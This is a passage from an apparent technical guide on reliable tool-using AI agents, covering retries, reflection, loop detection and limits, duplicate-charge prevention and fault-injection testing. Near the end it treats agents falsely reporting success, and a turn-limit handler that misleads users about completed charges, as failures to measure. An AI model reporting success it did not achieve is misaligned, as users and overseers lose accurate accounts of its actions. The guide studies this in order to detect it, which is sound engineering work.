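1. The first attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*₀.
2. A later attempt takes place only if all earlier ones failed, so each of the *K* − 1 later attempts fails with probability 1 − *p*₁.
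3. All *K* attempts therefore fail with probability (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)<sup>*K*−1</sup>, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

***P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)<sup>*K*−1</sup>.**

Yang applies this formula to results from Verdent, a company that tested its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems in one attempt and 81.2% within three. With *p*₀ = 0.761 and *p*₁ = 0.113, the formula gives 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 0.812, which matches the three-attempt result. If every attempt had the same 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap of 17.4 percentage points between 98.6% and the actual 81.2% to contamination.

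The match isn't evidence for the model, because Yang calculated *p*₁ from the 81.2%. With one unknown and one result to fit, the formula would have matched any result from 76.1% to 100%.

Differences in difficulty explain the same numbers equally well. Suppose there is no contamination, and the agent always solves 73% of the problems and has an 11.3% chance per attempt of solving each of the others. It then solves 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.113, or about 76%, on the first attempt and 1 − 0.27 × 0.887³, or about 81%, within three. Later attempts succeed less often because the easy problems have already been solved.

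Yang's other data support the same conclusion. Two coding agents that started afresh for each attempt also solved far fewer problems than they would have if every attempt had an equal chance of success. One solved 33.2% of its problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five, where equal chances would give 86.7%. Yang attributes these gaps to problem difficulty, since there was no old context to contaminate later attempts. But the contamination formula also fits both agents perfectly, with *p*₁ at about 0.07, so a good fit can't show that contamination occurred.

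It is also uncertain that Verdent's three attempts shared a context. Yang infers this from the company's phrase "three consecutive attempts on the same issue." And the theorem that a clean restart always helps follows directly from the assumption that *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀, so it can't support that assumption. (A builder should also avoid the paper's formula for the best number of steps per attempt. Its derivation uses the chance that the first attempt succeeds where it needs the chance that it fails.)

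### When a clean restart helps

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about how the model picks its tokens. Gumaan's agent used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Yang's formula for clean restarts assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same chance of success. That requires variation between attempts, which sampling provides by picking tokens at random according to their probabilities.

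Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to a wrong call and 40% to the right one, and the two calls differ in a single token. With greedy decoding, it makes the wrong call after every clean restart. With sampling, it has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of making the right call at least once in three attempts. Many builders lower the temperature, which makes sampling favour the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.2, the probability of the wrong call rises to 88%, and the chance of making the right call within three attempts falls to 31%.

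*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on temperature, though from a different type of language model. The agents repeated themselves more at the lower of two temperatures in 21 of 24 comparisons.

Neither Gumaan nor Yang compared clean and contaminated retries on real tasks with sampling, so the size of any benefit is unknown. A clean restart discards the error message, and the model in the example still has a 60% chance of repeating its mistake even with sampling. A restart with a short note about the failure, as in Reflexion, keeps the diagnosis but leaves out the failed call.

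Clearing the context is riskier when an agent's actions have side effects. If the first attempt timed out while charging a customer, the restarted agent has no record of the charge in its context and will probably make it again. The scaffold can clear the model's transcript, but it must keep the ledger and the idempotency keys, and show the restarted agent which actions succeeded and which are unresolved.

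### Asking an untrained model to reflect

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested a general self-reflection step as a baseline for its own method. The agent analysed and revised its intermediate outputs before giving its final response. The paper compared this agent with one using ReAct, the common pattern in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times.

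| Model and domain | Success in one run, ReAct | Success in one run, reflection | Success in all five runs, ReAct | Success in all five runs, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, shop | 17.2% | 31.3% | 8.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, shop | 25.2% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, shop | 43.5% | 42.9% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 32.0% | 33.2% | 26.0% | 14.0% |
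| Qwen3-14B, airline | 18.4% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 30.4% | 25.2% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, airline | 24.4% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Reflection raised the success rate for a single run in five of the eight rows, but the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs fell in five of the eight. On average, the single-run rate rose by 1.4 percentage points and the share solved in all five runs fell by 1.7. There were only 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

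On the airline tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved about as many tasks per run with reflection as without it, but the number it solved in all five runs fell from 13 to 7 of the 50. Reflection apparently made its behaviour less consistent, which is a drawback for an agent that handles the same kind of request every day.

Saeidi and colleagues don't report repeated actions or token use for this baseline. They do report output length and time for another form of extra reasoning, the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-32B, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before it acts. On the airline tasks, this mode increased the average output from about 1,150 tokens to 5,730 and the time from 60 to 221 seconds. A short reflection after an occasional error would add far less to both.

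All the models in this comparison were open and had 4 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

### Training a model to reflect

A model can also learn to reflect from examples of failed calls and their repairs. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, built about 5,000 such examples by taking correct sequences of tool calls and changing the order of the tools, repeating a call, choosing the wrong tool, or corrupting an argument. A language model simulated the resulting error messages and drafted a reflection for each, and two people spent 18 days correcting the drafts. The researchers then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters by rewarding them for a good diagnosis and the right corrected call.

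On about 1,000 new broken calls, Llama-3.1-8B performed as follows:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Repaired in one try | Repaired within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Prompted to reflect | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| Trained to imitate the examples | 3.2% | 16.9% |
| Trained with rewards | 4.7% | 26.4% |

Training worked better than a prompt, but the model's first try still failed on more than 95% of the broken calls. The five tries are separate attempts at the same broken call, and a live agent can't always make that many. The test also used the same four kinds of mistake as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

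On a separate benchmark of longer conversations involving tool use, the three trained models improved by 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points, reaching between 7% and 21%. Su and colleagues also report fewer redundant calls, though their main results measure repairs and accuracy. They point out that larger models may have less to gain.

In *ReGRPO*, Zhang and Shou (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that works with images and documents. Each of its reflections includes the type of error, the evidence for it, and a plan to fix it. For example, if a text-recognition tool returns nothing, the model might write that it selected the wrong part of the image and should select a larger area. A small length penalty discourages unnecessarily long reflections.

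The table gives the share of correct answers on two benchmarks, GTA, which mostly uses images, and GAIA, which mostly uses documents.

| Training | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Successful examples only | 53.9% | 17.0% |
| Examples of failures, reflections and repairs | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| Rewards, without reflection | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| Rewards, with free-form reflection | 65.3% | 21.4% |
| Rewards, with three-part reflection | 67.7% | 23.4% |

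On GTA, most of the improvement came from training with rewards, and three-part reflection added about 3 points. On GAIA, reflection accounted for most of the improvement. The versions with reflection also started from different training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection.

In use, the model reflects when a tool reports an error or returns nothing, or when its confidence in the call is below its average confidence over earlier steps in the task. It reflects at most once per step, which limits the overhead. But if confidence rises and falls without a trend, it will be below that average on around half the steps, so reflections could still be frequent.

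The trigger is also unsafe for tools with side effects, because it fires after the action has run and the model then makes a corrective call. In Zhang and Shou's setting, where an action might read text from a receipt, a needless second call wastes a little time. But if the action was a charge that went through, the corrective call could make a second charge. A builder who borrows this design should check confidence before the action runs, and read back the state after an empty reply.

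### Rescoring actions instead of writing about them

Qiu and colleagues reduce repeats without any written reflection. They work with diffusion language models, which start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. These models tend to repeat failed actions. In 208 situations where an agent had got stuck, the researchers replaced the agent's goal with ten others and checked whether it still preferred the repeated action to an alternative. The preference changed in only 6.6% of cases for LLaDA, a diffusion model, compared with 44.4% for an ordinary model, so LLaDA was choosing the repeated action almost regardless of the task.

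Their method, Reflect Reverse, makes use of this:

1. The model proposes 20 possible actions, and the scaffold removes duplicates.
2. For each action, the scaffold hides parts of the task description and measures how well the model can fill them in from the history and that action.
3. The scaffold picks an action at random, favouring those that made the task description easier to reconstruct.

An action that the model favours only because it is already in the transcript gives few clues about the task, so it scores poorly.

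Qiu and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models on simulated household tasks, science experiments, a grid world and text adventures. Reflect Reverse had the lowest rate of repeats in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature. Compared with running the first valid action, it also raised average task success in 13 of them. In the best cases, success rose from 8.7% to 16.2% on the household tasks and from 11.6% to 20.2% in the grid world.

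The method requires several extra passes through the model for every distinct action the model proposes. If 10 of the 20 proposals are distinct and the scaffold hides the task description in four different ways for each, one decision takes 40 extra passes. The model must also be able to fill in text in any order, which ordinary left-to-right models, including most of those behind today's agents, can't easily do.

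Fewer repeats didn't always mean more completed tasks. When the researchers scored actions in the usual direction, by how well they followed from the task, one model at one temperature repeated itself less on the household tasks than it did without rescoring, but also completed fewer of them.

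## Retry limits and loop detection

Reflection and training make repeated mistakes rarer, but some attempts will keep failing, so the scaffold also needs a rule for when to stop. It can set limits in advance, or monitor the transcript for signs that the agent is stuck in a loop.

### Which errors to retry, and how soon

Automatic retries suit only errors that the service documents as temporary, such as a 429. A scaffold should not automatically retry after a permanent error, or after a charge times out if it has no idempotency key and a read-back can't show whether it went through.

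The scaffold should wait longer after each failure, so that an overloaded service has time to recover. With exponential backoff, the wait before retry *n* is a random time between zero and

min(*M*, *b* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>).

With *b* at 2 seconds and *M* at 60, the longest possible waits are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, so five retries add 31 seconds on average. Randomizing the waits spreads out the retries when many agents fail together. If 500 agents hit the same outage and all wait exactly two seconds, the service gets another 500 requests at once. Some services send a wait time in a `Retry-After` header, and the scaffold should then wait at least that long.

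### One budget for every layer

Retries multiply across layers, so even one each for the network client, the tool wrapper and the model allows eight requests. A builder can avoid this by turning off the client's and the wrapper's own retries and keeping a single budget for each intended action, stored in the ledger next to the action's key:

```python
def send_with_budget(step_id, request):
    budget = ledger.budget(step_id)
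    # reserve() saves the new attempt as pending before it returns True.
    # It returns False if the budget is used up, or if the last attempt
    # ended in anything other than a temporary error.
    while budget.reserve():
        if budget.attempts > 1:
            sleep(uniform(0, min(60, 2 ** (budget.attempts - 1))))
        outcome = classify(send_once(request))
        budget.record(outcome)
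        if outcome != "temporary":
            return outcome
    return "stopped"
```

The retry budget is attached to the action, not the tool call, so the model can't get a new budget by requesting the same charge again. If the process crashes during an attempt, the ledger still lists that attempt as pending, and the function won't send another until a read-back shows whether the pending one went through. The function covers repeats of an unchanged request. When the model corrects a malformed amount, the scaffold should allow the new request but count it against the same budget.

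The run as a whole needs limits on steps, time and spending. A step limit alone controls spending poorly, because the cost of reprocessing the transcript grows faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds the same number of tokens, a 40-turn run reprocesses 17 times as many tokens as a 10-turn run.

### Why a cap doesn't prevent a duplicate payment

If a charge goes through but its confirmation gets lost, a single retry is enough to charge the customer twice. The customer has then paid 800 dollars, even though the scaffold stayed within its retry limit. Mansoor and colleagues' direct-retry agents often duplicated side effects despite being limited to one retry per operation.

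A cap of *n* attempts limits the damage to *n* charges, or somewhat more if the transport delivers a request twice. This helps because three charges are much easier to refund than 27. But only a cap of zero retries stops the scaffold from causing a duplicate, and with that cap some charges are missed.

### Choosing the number of attempts

Each retry usually helps less than the one before, because the failures that a retry can fix are fixed first. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, measured this for an agent picking a suitable tool from a list that included misleading ones. After a wrong choice, the agent received a simulated result, such as a permission error or irrelevant output. The table gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on how often Llama-3.1-8B ended up with a suitable tool.

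| Retries allowed | Tools with misleading labels | Near-copies crowding the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| One | 57% | 61% |
| One, with the failed tool removed | 63% | 67% |
| Two, with the result of each attempt shown | 70% | 73% |

With 1,000 trials, these limits are only two or three points above the observed rates, so the differences between rows are a reasonable estimate of the gains. One retry added 7 points to the initial 50%, but it would have added 25 if the second attempt had the same chance as the first. Removing the failed tool nearly doubled the 7-point gain, so what changes between attempts can matter as much as the number of attempts. The last row changes both, so we can't tell from it which one helped. Yeon and colleagues apply this measure only to actions that the agent can recover from. For irreversible actions, they count the first wrong call as a failure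 whatever happens afterwards.

To choose a cap, a builder can compare the gain and the risk of each attempt. Let *p* be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, *G* the value of success, *c* the cost of an attempt, *r* the chance that it does harm and *H* the size of that harm. Another attempt is worthwhile while

***p*·*G* > *c* + *r*·*H*.**

Suppose 60% of the failures that look temporary really are, and each retry of those has a 50% chance of working. Retrying never fixes the other 40%. The first retry therefore works 30% of the time. If it fails, the problem is more likely to be permanent, so the second retry has only a 21% chance of working (0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4)). A successful retry avoids a handover to a person, which would cost 2 dollars.

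| Retry | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 60 cents |
| Second | 21% | 43 cents |
| Third | 14% | 27 cents |
| Fourth | 8% | 16 cents |
| Fifth | 4% | 9 cents |

If an attempt costs 10 cents in tokens and waiting and can do no harm, the cap should be four retries. If the action is a charge without an idempotency key, a retry could create a duplicate that does 20 dollars of harm. If this happens in 1% of retries because the scaffold mistakes an ambiguous error for a temporary one, the expected cost of each retry is 30 cents and the cap should be two. After a timeout, the chance of a duplicate might be 50%. The expected cost of a retry is then more than 10 dollars, for a gain of at most 2 dollars, so the scaffold shouldn't retry.

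Developers can calculate the success rates from logs by counting how often the first, second and third retries worked for each tool and type of error.

### How a loop detector works

A cap treats every attempt alike, so an agent can use up a 40-step limit by making the same useless search 40 times. A loop detector can step in earlier:

1. Normalise the call, for example by removing extra spaces and sorting the arguments, so that differences in formatting don't count.
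2. Compare the call and its result with those of earlier steps.
3. If they match often enough, act. The scaffold can warn the model, block the call, switch to a stronger model or stop the run.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest version, in which a single exact repeat counts as a loop. If *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the call at step *t*, *o*<sub>*t*</sub> its result and κ the normalisation, step *t* is a loop when (κ(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>), *o*<sub>*t*</sub>) matches the pair from an earlier step. In one example, an agent counting clusters of servers searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it had never marked that server as visited.

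A loop detector can avoid many false alarms by comparing the results of calls as well as the calls themselves. When Chen and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, 24.9% of its steps repeated a call and got the same result, but another 10.6% repeated a call and got a new result. A detector that compared only the calls would have wrongly flagged about 30% of the repeats.

Legitimate polling still looks like a loop. An agent that checks a deployment every minute gets "in progress" each time until the deployment finishes, and an agent doing a read-back to see whether a charge went through may query the list of charges four times and find nothing each time. Some duplicate blockers answer a repeated call with the stored result of the first. For a read-back, this would be worse than no blocker, because the agent would keep seeing the old empty list after the charge had appeared and might charge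 again. Status queries therefore need an exemption from the detector and their own time limit.

Exact matching misses reworded calls, such as a search for "invoice 1042" followed by one for "invoice no. 1042". Looser matching would catch these but would also flag a lot of normal work. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments that returned the same result or differed only by a small edit. These appeared in more than three quarters of runs, and when the full history was available, they were more common in runs that succeeded.

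Two successful charges normally return different confirmation numbers, so a loop detector that requires identical results would treat a duplicate payment as progress. Even if the results matched, the detector could compare them only after the customer had paid twice. For actions with side effects, it is better to check each new call against the ledger before running it.

### Compressing the history makes loops more common

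Long-running agents often compress their history to fit the model's context. Chen and colleagues tested how this compression affects looping, using 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into long series of small tool calls. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the model summarised everything except its instructions, the task and the six latest messages.

With the full history, 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a loop. Compressing the history raised this to 57.3%, and to 64.7% when it was compressed at 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, went from 33.1% to 61.9% on the tasks long enough to trigger compression. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs with or without compression. These token limits are very small, and an agent that compresses its history far less often may be affected less.

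To find the cause, the researchers removed the record of the most recent completed call at 300 points in compressed runs. The model then immediately repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in place. A record of a completed call therefore made a repeat less likely, whereas in Gumaan's much smaller models a record of a failed call made one more likely.

A short record can work almost as well as a full one. In another test, at points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the full record, 17.6% with a one-line note of the action and its result, and 43.3% with neither. But a note doesn't reliably prevent loops over a whole run. Agents given summaries that listed the actions tried still looped in 62.7% of runs, and in about a quarter of the ordinary compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for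 word in the context.

If the agent repeats a charge because the compressed history omits it, the repeat costs the customer 400 dollars. The scaffold therefore has to keep the ledger outside the compressed history, and it should add a line for each completed write to every new summary.

### Blocking, reflecting and training

Chen and colleagues then compared ways to reduce loops in the compressed Qwen3-8B agent.

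| Measure | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Block exact duplicates | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| Reflexion when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Stop when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |
| Temperature of 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 | 18,500 |
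| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |

The blocker's 46.7% includes calls it refused. Counting only calls that ran, the figure is 5.7%, about as low as with training. The agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it spent tokens on each refused call. A blocker can therefore be a good way to stop repeated side effects, provided it recognises them, but it does little to save tokens.

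Reflection and reminders had little effect. Stopping stuck runs saved some tokens but may have prevented a few tasks from being solved, since some agents recover from a loop on their own. The differences in success among the untrained versions are small enough to be due to chance.

DeLoop training takes its examples from the agent's own runs. For each looping call, it finds the first different, non-looping action later in the same run. It then trains the model to prefer that action to the looping call, given the history just before the call. This requires no manual labels or information about whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 training pairs came from failed runs. Both actions in the pair matter, since training the model only to imitate the better one left loops in 37.7% of runs.

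Some of the improvement comes from the trained model finishing sooner. At points where the original model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Loops also became rarer at any given stage of a run. Between the sixth and tenth steps, they made up 22.3% of the original model's actions and 4.1% of the trained model's. A version with a higher learning rate looped in only 0.7% of runs, but it took 1.6 steps per task and solved just 19.3% of tasks. Because an agent can avoid loops by giving up early, loop rate is a reliable measure of improvement only when tracked together with success.

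The method also reduced loops in larger models, from 42.9% to 12.3% of runs for Qwen3-14B and from 38.5% to 12.9% for Qwen3-32B, and both solved about 7 percentage points more tasks. Results on other tasks were mixed. A version with training pairs from additional benchmarks reduced loops from 22.4% to 1.2% on web research with no change in accuracy, but only from 96.5% to 83.5% on simulated science experiments, where success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. Builders who use a model through a commercial API generally can't train it this way.

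For Qwen3-8B, 85% of runs with loops failed, compared with 68% of runs without them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. This is only a correlation, and hard tasks take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to loop. Removing nine in ten looping runs barely changed the number of tasks Qwen3-8B solved, so loops probably didn't cause most of those runs to fail. The loops in these experiments were also wasteful rather than damaging, since repeating a search in a programming exercise only uses extra tokens.

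### Loops without any limit

Some published agents have no effective limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IAL-Scan, a program that reads an agent's source code without running it. It looks for cycles that can keep calling a model or tool, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

IAL-Scan reported 74 such cycles across 6,549 Python projects. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Seventeen were retries without a cap. In one, a planner asked the model for a plan until the answer parsed, and silently discarded every parsing error. In another, an assistant from NVIDIA responded to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the history and asking again, so each failed attempt made the next one more expensive.

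Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed case, partly because IAL-Scan accepts a framework's default limit as sufficient. The true number is higher, since checking the output of two other methods on 264 of the projects found seven cases that IAL-Scan had missed. The cases are flaws found in code rather than observed endless runs.

A turn limit can fail to bound a whole run if it covers only part of it. For example, an agent may be limited to ten turns, but a second model grades its work and sends it back until the result is good enough. The ten-turn limit resets each round, and nothing limits the number of rounds. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply a single budget to the whole execution path.

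### Limits in current frameworks

The defaults differ in what they count and what they do when the limit is reached.

| Framework | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns, each with one model call | 10 | Raises an error, or runs the builder's handler |
| LangGraph | Supersteps, or rounds of running the graph's nodes | On, adjustable | Raises an error |
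| OpenHands | Repeated patterns since the last user message | On | Can halt the run |
| Vstorm's agent toolkit | Identical calls in a row | On, triggers at the third | Intervenes, with an error as one option |
| OpenRouter's detector | A streak of repeats | Thresholds set by the builder | Observes, blocks, switches model or stops |

The figure of 10 turns comes from Tessl's *Core Agents*, a copy of the toolkit's reference. This limit is fairly low. Agents in LIMBO averaged 8.7 tool calls per run, so with one call per turn, many ordinary runs would reach it. LangChain advises LangGraph developers who hit the limit unexpectedly to look for a cycle in their graph, and shows how to raise the limit to 1,000 for complex graphs. If an unintended cycle is the cause, raising the limit only lets the agent run longer before it fails, which costs more.

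OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* describes the most detailed rules. They trigger after four identical pairs of action and result, three repeats of an action that ends in an error, three messages in a row without progress, or six cycles of alternating between two actions. They also trigger on repeated errors from an overfull context. The detector compares the agent's stated reasoning as well as its action, so an agent that justifies the same command in new words each time could avoid detection. The detector in Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* checks for repeated commands by comparing only the tool and its arguments, which makes it stricter on polling.

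OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* warns against blocking repeated calls without ever stopping the agent, because the model can keep requesting the blocked call. It lets a builder exempt tools that can be called repeatedly without harm, and it can hand the next turn to a stronger model before switching back to the cheaper one.

### What to do when a limit is reached

Stopping with an error can throw away finished work. In a question on LangChain's forum, *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reports that LangGraph's error doesn't return the partial result. A user of OpenAI's toolkit describes the same problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* and tried to get around it by catching the error and running another round.

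That workaround is itself a retry, and without the ledger it can repeat a charge from the first run. OpenAI's *Running agents* now documents a handler that returns a final answer in place of the error. In its example, the answer explains that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit and asks for a narrower request. This message would mislead the billing agent's user by suggesting that nothing happened. The handler should read the ledger and report, for example, that the charge for invoice 1042 went through, that the receipt timed out but may have gone out, and that nobody should repeat either without checking first.

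## Testing whether the checks work in a given agent

The results so far come from other people's agents, tools and mixes of faults. A builder can test whether a check helps the billing agent by running the agent against a copy of its services that is set up to make requests fail.

### Setting up the test

1. List every tool that writes. For each one, note how often a task should use it, whether it accepts a key, how the agent can query the result, how long the query lags, and whether anyone can undo the action.
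2. Build a sandbox version of each service that records every real effect in a test ledger. The agent and its scaffold must have no access to this ledger, which is separate from the one the scaffold keeps for its own actions.
3. Inject one fault per run at the service boundary, below every layer that can retry.
4. Run the same cases without the checks, with each check alone, and with all of them.
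5. Starting from the full set, remove one check at a time.

If a builder fakes the timeout inside the tool wrapper, the test can't reveal the network client's silent retries, because the client never receives the error that would trigger them.

A small proxy in front of the sandbox service is enough for the main faults:

```python
def handle(request, fault):
    if not fault.matches(request) or service.would_reject(request):
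        return service.execute(request)      # the fault stays armed
    fault.disarm()

    if fault.kind == "lost_request":
        return timeout()
    if fault.kind == "lost_reply":
        service.execute(request)
        return timeout()
    if fault.kind == "late_commit":
        clock.schedule(fault.delay, service.execute, request)
        return timeout()
    if fault.kind == "redelivery":
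        reply = service.execute(request)
        service.execute(request)
        return reply
```

The second condition in the first line comes from LIMBO. If the agent's first charge has a malformed amount, the service rejects it as usual, and LIMBO holds the fault for the next matching request. LIMBO also uses a simulated clock, so a two-hour delay takes no real time. It waits for pending requests to finish before grading. Without this wait, a late duplicate would land after the test had counted the run as a success.

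It's worth testing the sandbox with scripted agents before paying for model calls. Li used agents whose results are predictable. An agent that always retries should create duplicates only where the first write took effect. One that reads back before retrying should fail when the first write commits late, and one that resends with the same key should succeed everywhere if the service honours keys. Any other result points to a mistake in the sandbox.

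### Cases that look the same to the agent

The code pairs a lost request with a lost reply. In both cases the agent sends the same charge and sees the same timeout, but the charge went through only when the reply was lost. The error text and the time that passes must also be identical, or the agent could learn to tell the cases apart in a way that wouldn't work in production.

An agent that always retries handles a lost request correctly but duplicates the charge when only the reply was lost. An agent that never retries fails the first case and passes the second. Both average 50% without checking whether the charge went through. If a pair counts only when the agent gets both cases right, these agents score zero, while an agent that checks for the charge before deciding whether to retry can score 100%.

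Testing only lost requests is very misleading because it makes the checks look useless. Sah and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 and injected faults at different moments. When the fault came before the service acted, plain retries recovered 78.4% of the runs that the agent could complete without a fault. Keys (78.9%) and read-backs (77.3%) did about the same, and none of the 3,028 runs across these three methods and a fourth contained a duplicate. When the reply was lost after the service had acted, plain retries recovered only 21.5%.

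Each faulted run also needs a matching run without the fault. In one of Sah and colleagues' workflows, which swapped parts of a stored file, two small Llama models failed all 240 fault-free runs. Their failures on the same workflow with a fault therefore don't show how well the models recover from faults.

A retry can also succeed by luck. In the RetryBench test with a misleadingly labelled second key, Liu and colleagues replayed each of 40 decisions in three possible histories. The task was complete and had exactly one effect in 41 of the 120 outcomes, but 11 of those came from retries with the useless key, which worked only because the original request had failed. It's therefore useful to record whether the agent had good grounds for a retry as well as how it turned out.

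### Grading the effects as well as the final state

Many agent tests check only the final state. In an example from Microsoft, the test compares the database after a booking agent has finished with the expected one, in which the booking contains a request for a quiet room and the support ticket is solved. Microsoft recommends this approach over prescribing a sequence of tool calls, because an agent that sensibly reads the ticket first would fail a test that expected it to start with the booking.

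That is a good reason not to grade the path, but the final state can hide harm. If the billing agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the balance is correct. A second email may leave no trace in the database. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about extra irreversible actions and checks the history of effects separately.

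The test ledger solves this without prescribing the agent's steps. For each required effect *j*, let *r*<sub>*j*</sub> be the number of times it should happen, *x*<sub>*j*</sub> the number of times it happened during the run, and *l*<sub>*j*</sub> the number still in place at the end. The agent completed the task if *l*<sub>*j*</sub> = *r*<sub>*j*</sub> for every effect and it damaged nothing else. It also acted exactly once if no *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is larger than *r*<sub>*j*</sub>. For the refunded charge, *r* = 1, *l* = 1 and *x* = 2, so the agent completed the task but made a duplicate charge.

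The ledger records only writes, so the builder also has to examine the transcript to catch an agent that skips a required lookup but happens to be right, as in Rabinovich and colleagues' airline tests.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Duplicate rate | Share of runs in which any effect happened more often than required, even if the agent later undid it |
| Exactly-once success | Share of runs that completed the task with no duplicate |
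| False-block rate | Share of valid calls that a check refused |
| False completion reports | Share of runs in which the agent reported success although the ledger shows a missing or duplicate effect |
| Added calls and tokens | Average difference between matching runs with and without the check |
| Median and tail latency | The time that half of the runs stay under, and the time that 95% or 99% stay under |

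The false-block rate is easiest to interpret in runs without faults. After a lost request, a check may block a harmless retry because the information available to it doesn't show that the retry is safe. Counting these blocks with ordinary mistakes would make a cautious check look badly written.

Test reports need a third category besides success and failure. An agent that ends with "the charge may have gone through, please check" hasn't completed the task, but it hasn't claimed anything false. Zhu and colleagues keep unknown outcomes and handovers separate from completions for this reason.

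A slow check can be hard to see in average or median run times. If a read-back adds 80 seconds after a timeout and 2% of runs have a timeout, the median doesn't change and the average rises by only 1.6 seconds. But the 99th percentile rises by roughly 80 seconds, which someone waiting for a receipt will notice.

A test with a fault in every run also exaggerates both delays and duplicates, so the builder has to reweight the results by how often each fault really occurs. With the rates of LIMBO's frontier models, an equal mix of lost replies and late commits gives a duplicate rate of about 28%, but the rate falls to about 1% if one in a hundred of these faults is a late commit.

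### Adding and removing checks

Two checks may prevent the same duplicates, so a check's measured effect can depend on whether it is added alone or removed from the full system. In the ToolGate experiment on contracts, adding precondition tests alone raised task success by 8.6 percentage points, but removing them from the full system lowered it by only 4.5 points, because the postcondition tests covered some of the same failures.

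If removing a check changes nothing, the builder should test the agent with only that check enabled before deleting it. If the check still has no effect, it is probably useless for the faults in the test. If it does work alone, it is a backup for another check and may be worth keeping if it adds little overhead.

The comparison also needs a baseline that reflects how the agent would really run, because almost any check looks good against an agent instructed to retry blindly. Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that chooses the next recovery step, such as waiting, querying or resending. The planner safely completed 28 of 37 simulated cases, the same number as each of three simpler methods. Comparing it only with blind retries would have made it look far more valuable than it was.

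### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the duplicate rate is *p*₁ without a check and *p*₂ with it, and *p̄* is the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the agent needs about

***n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

independent runs. For the drop from 28% to 4% that keys brought in LIMBO, this gives 36 runs per version. For a drop from 23% to 20%, it gives about 2,900. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a builder can test a large improvement in an afternoon and may never be able to afford a test of a small one.

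Running both versions on identical cases makes small differences easier to detect. When Li ran 868 cases twice under the same conditions, both runs produced a duplicate or neither did in 96% of cases. Suppose, then, that by chance 2% of pairs have a duplicate only in the first run and another 2% only in the second. If a check lowers the rate from 23% to 20%, 5% of pairs might have a duplicate only in the run without the check and 2% only in the run with it. A test that compares these two shares would require about 610 pairs of runs, instead of 2,900 runs per version without pairing. For the drop from 28% to 4%, pairing saves practically no runs.

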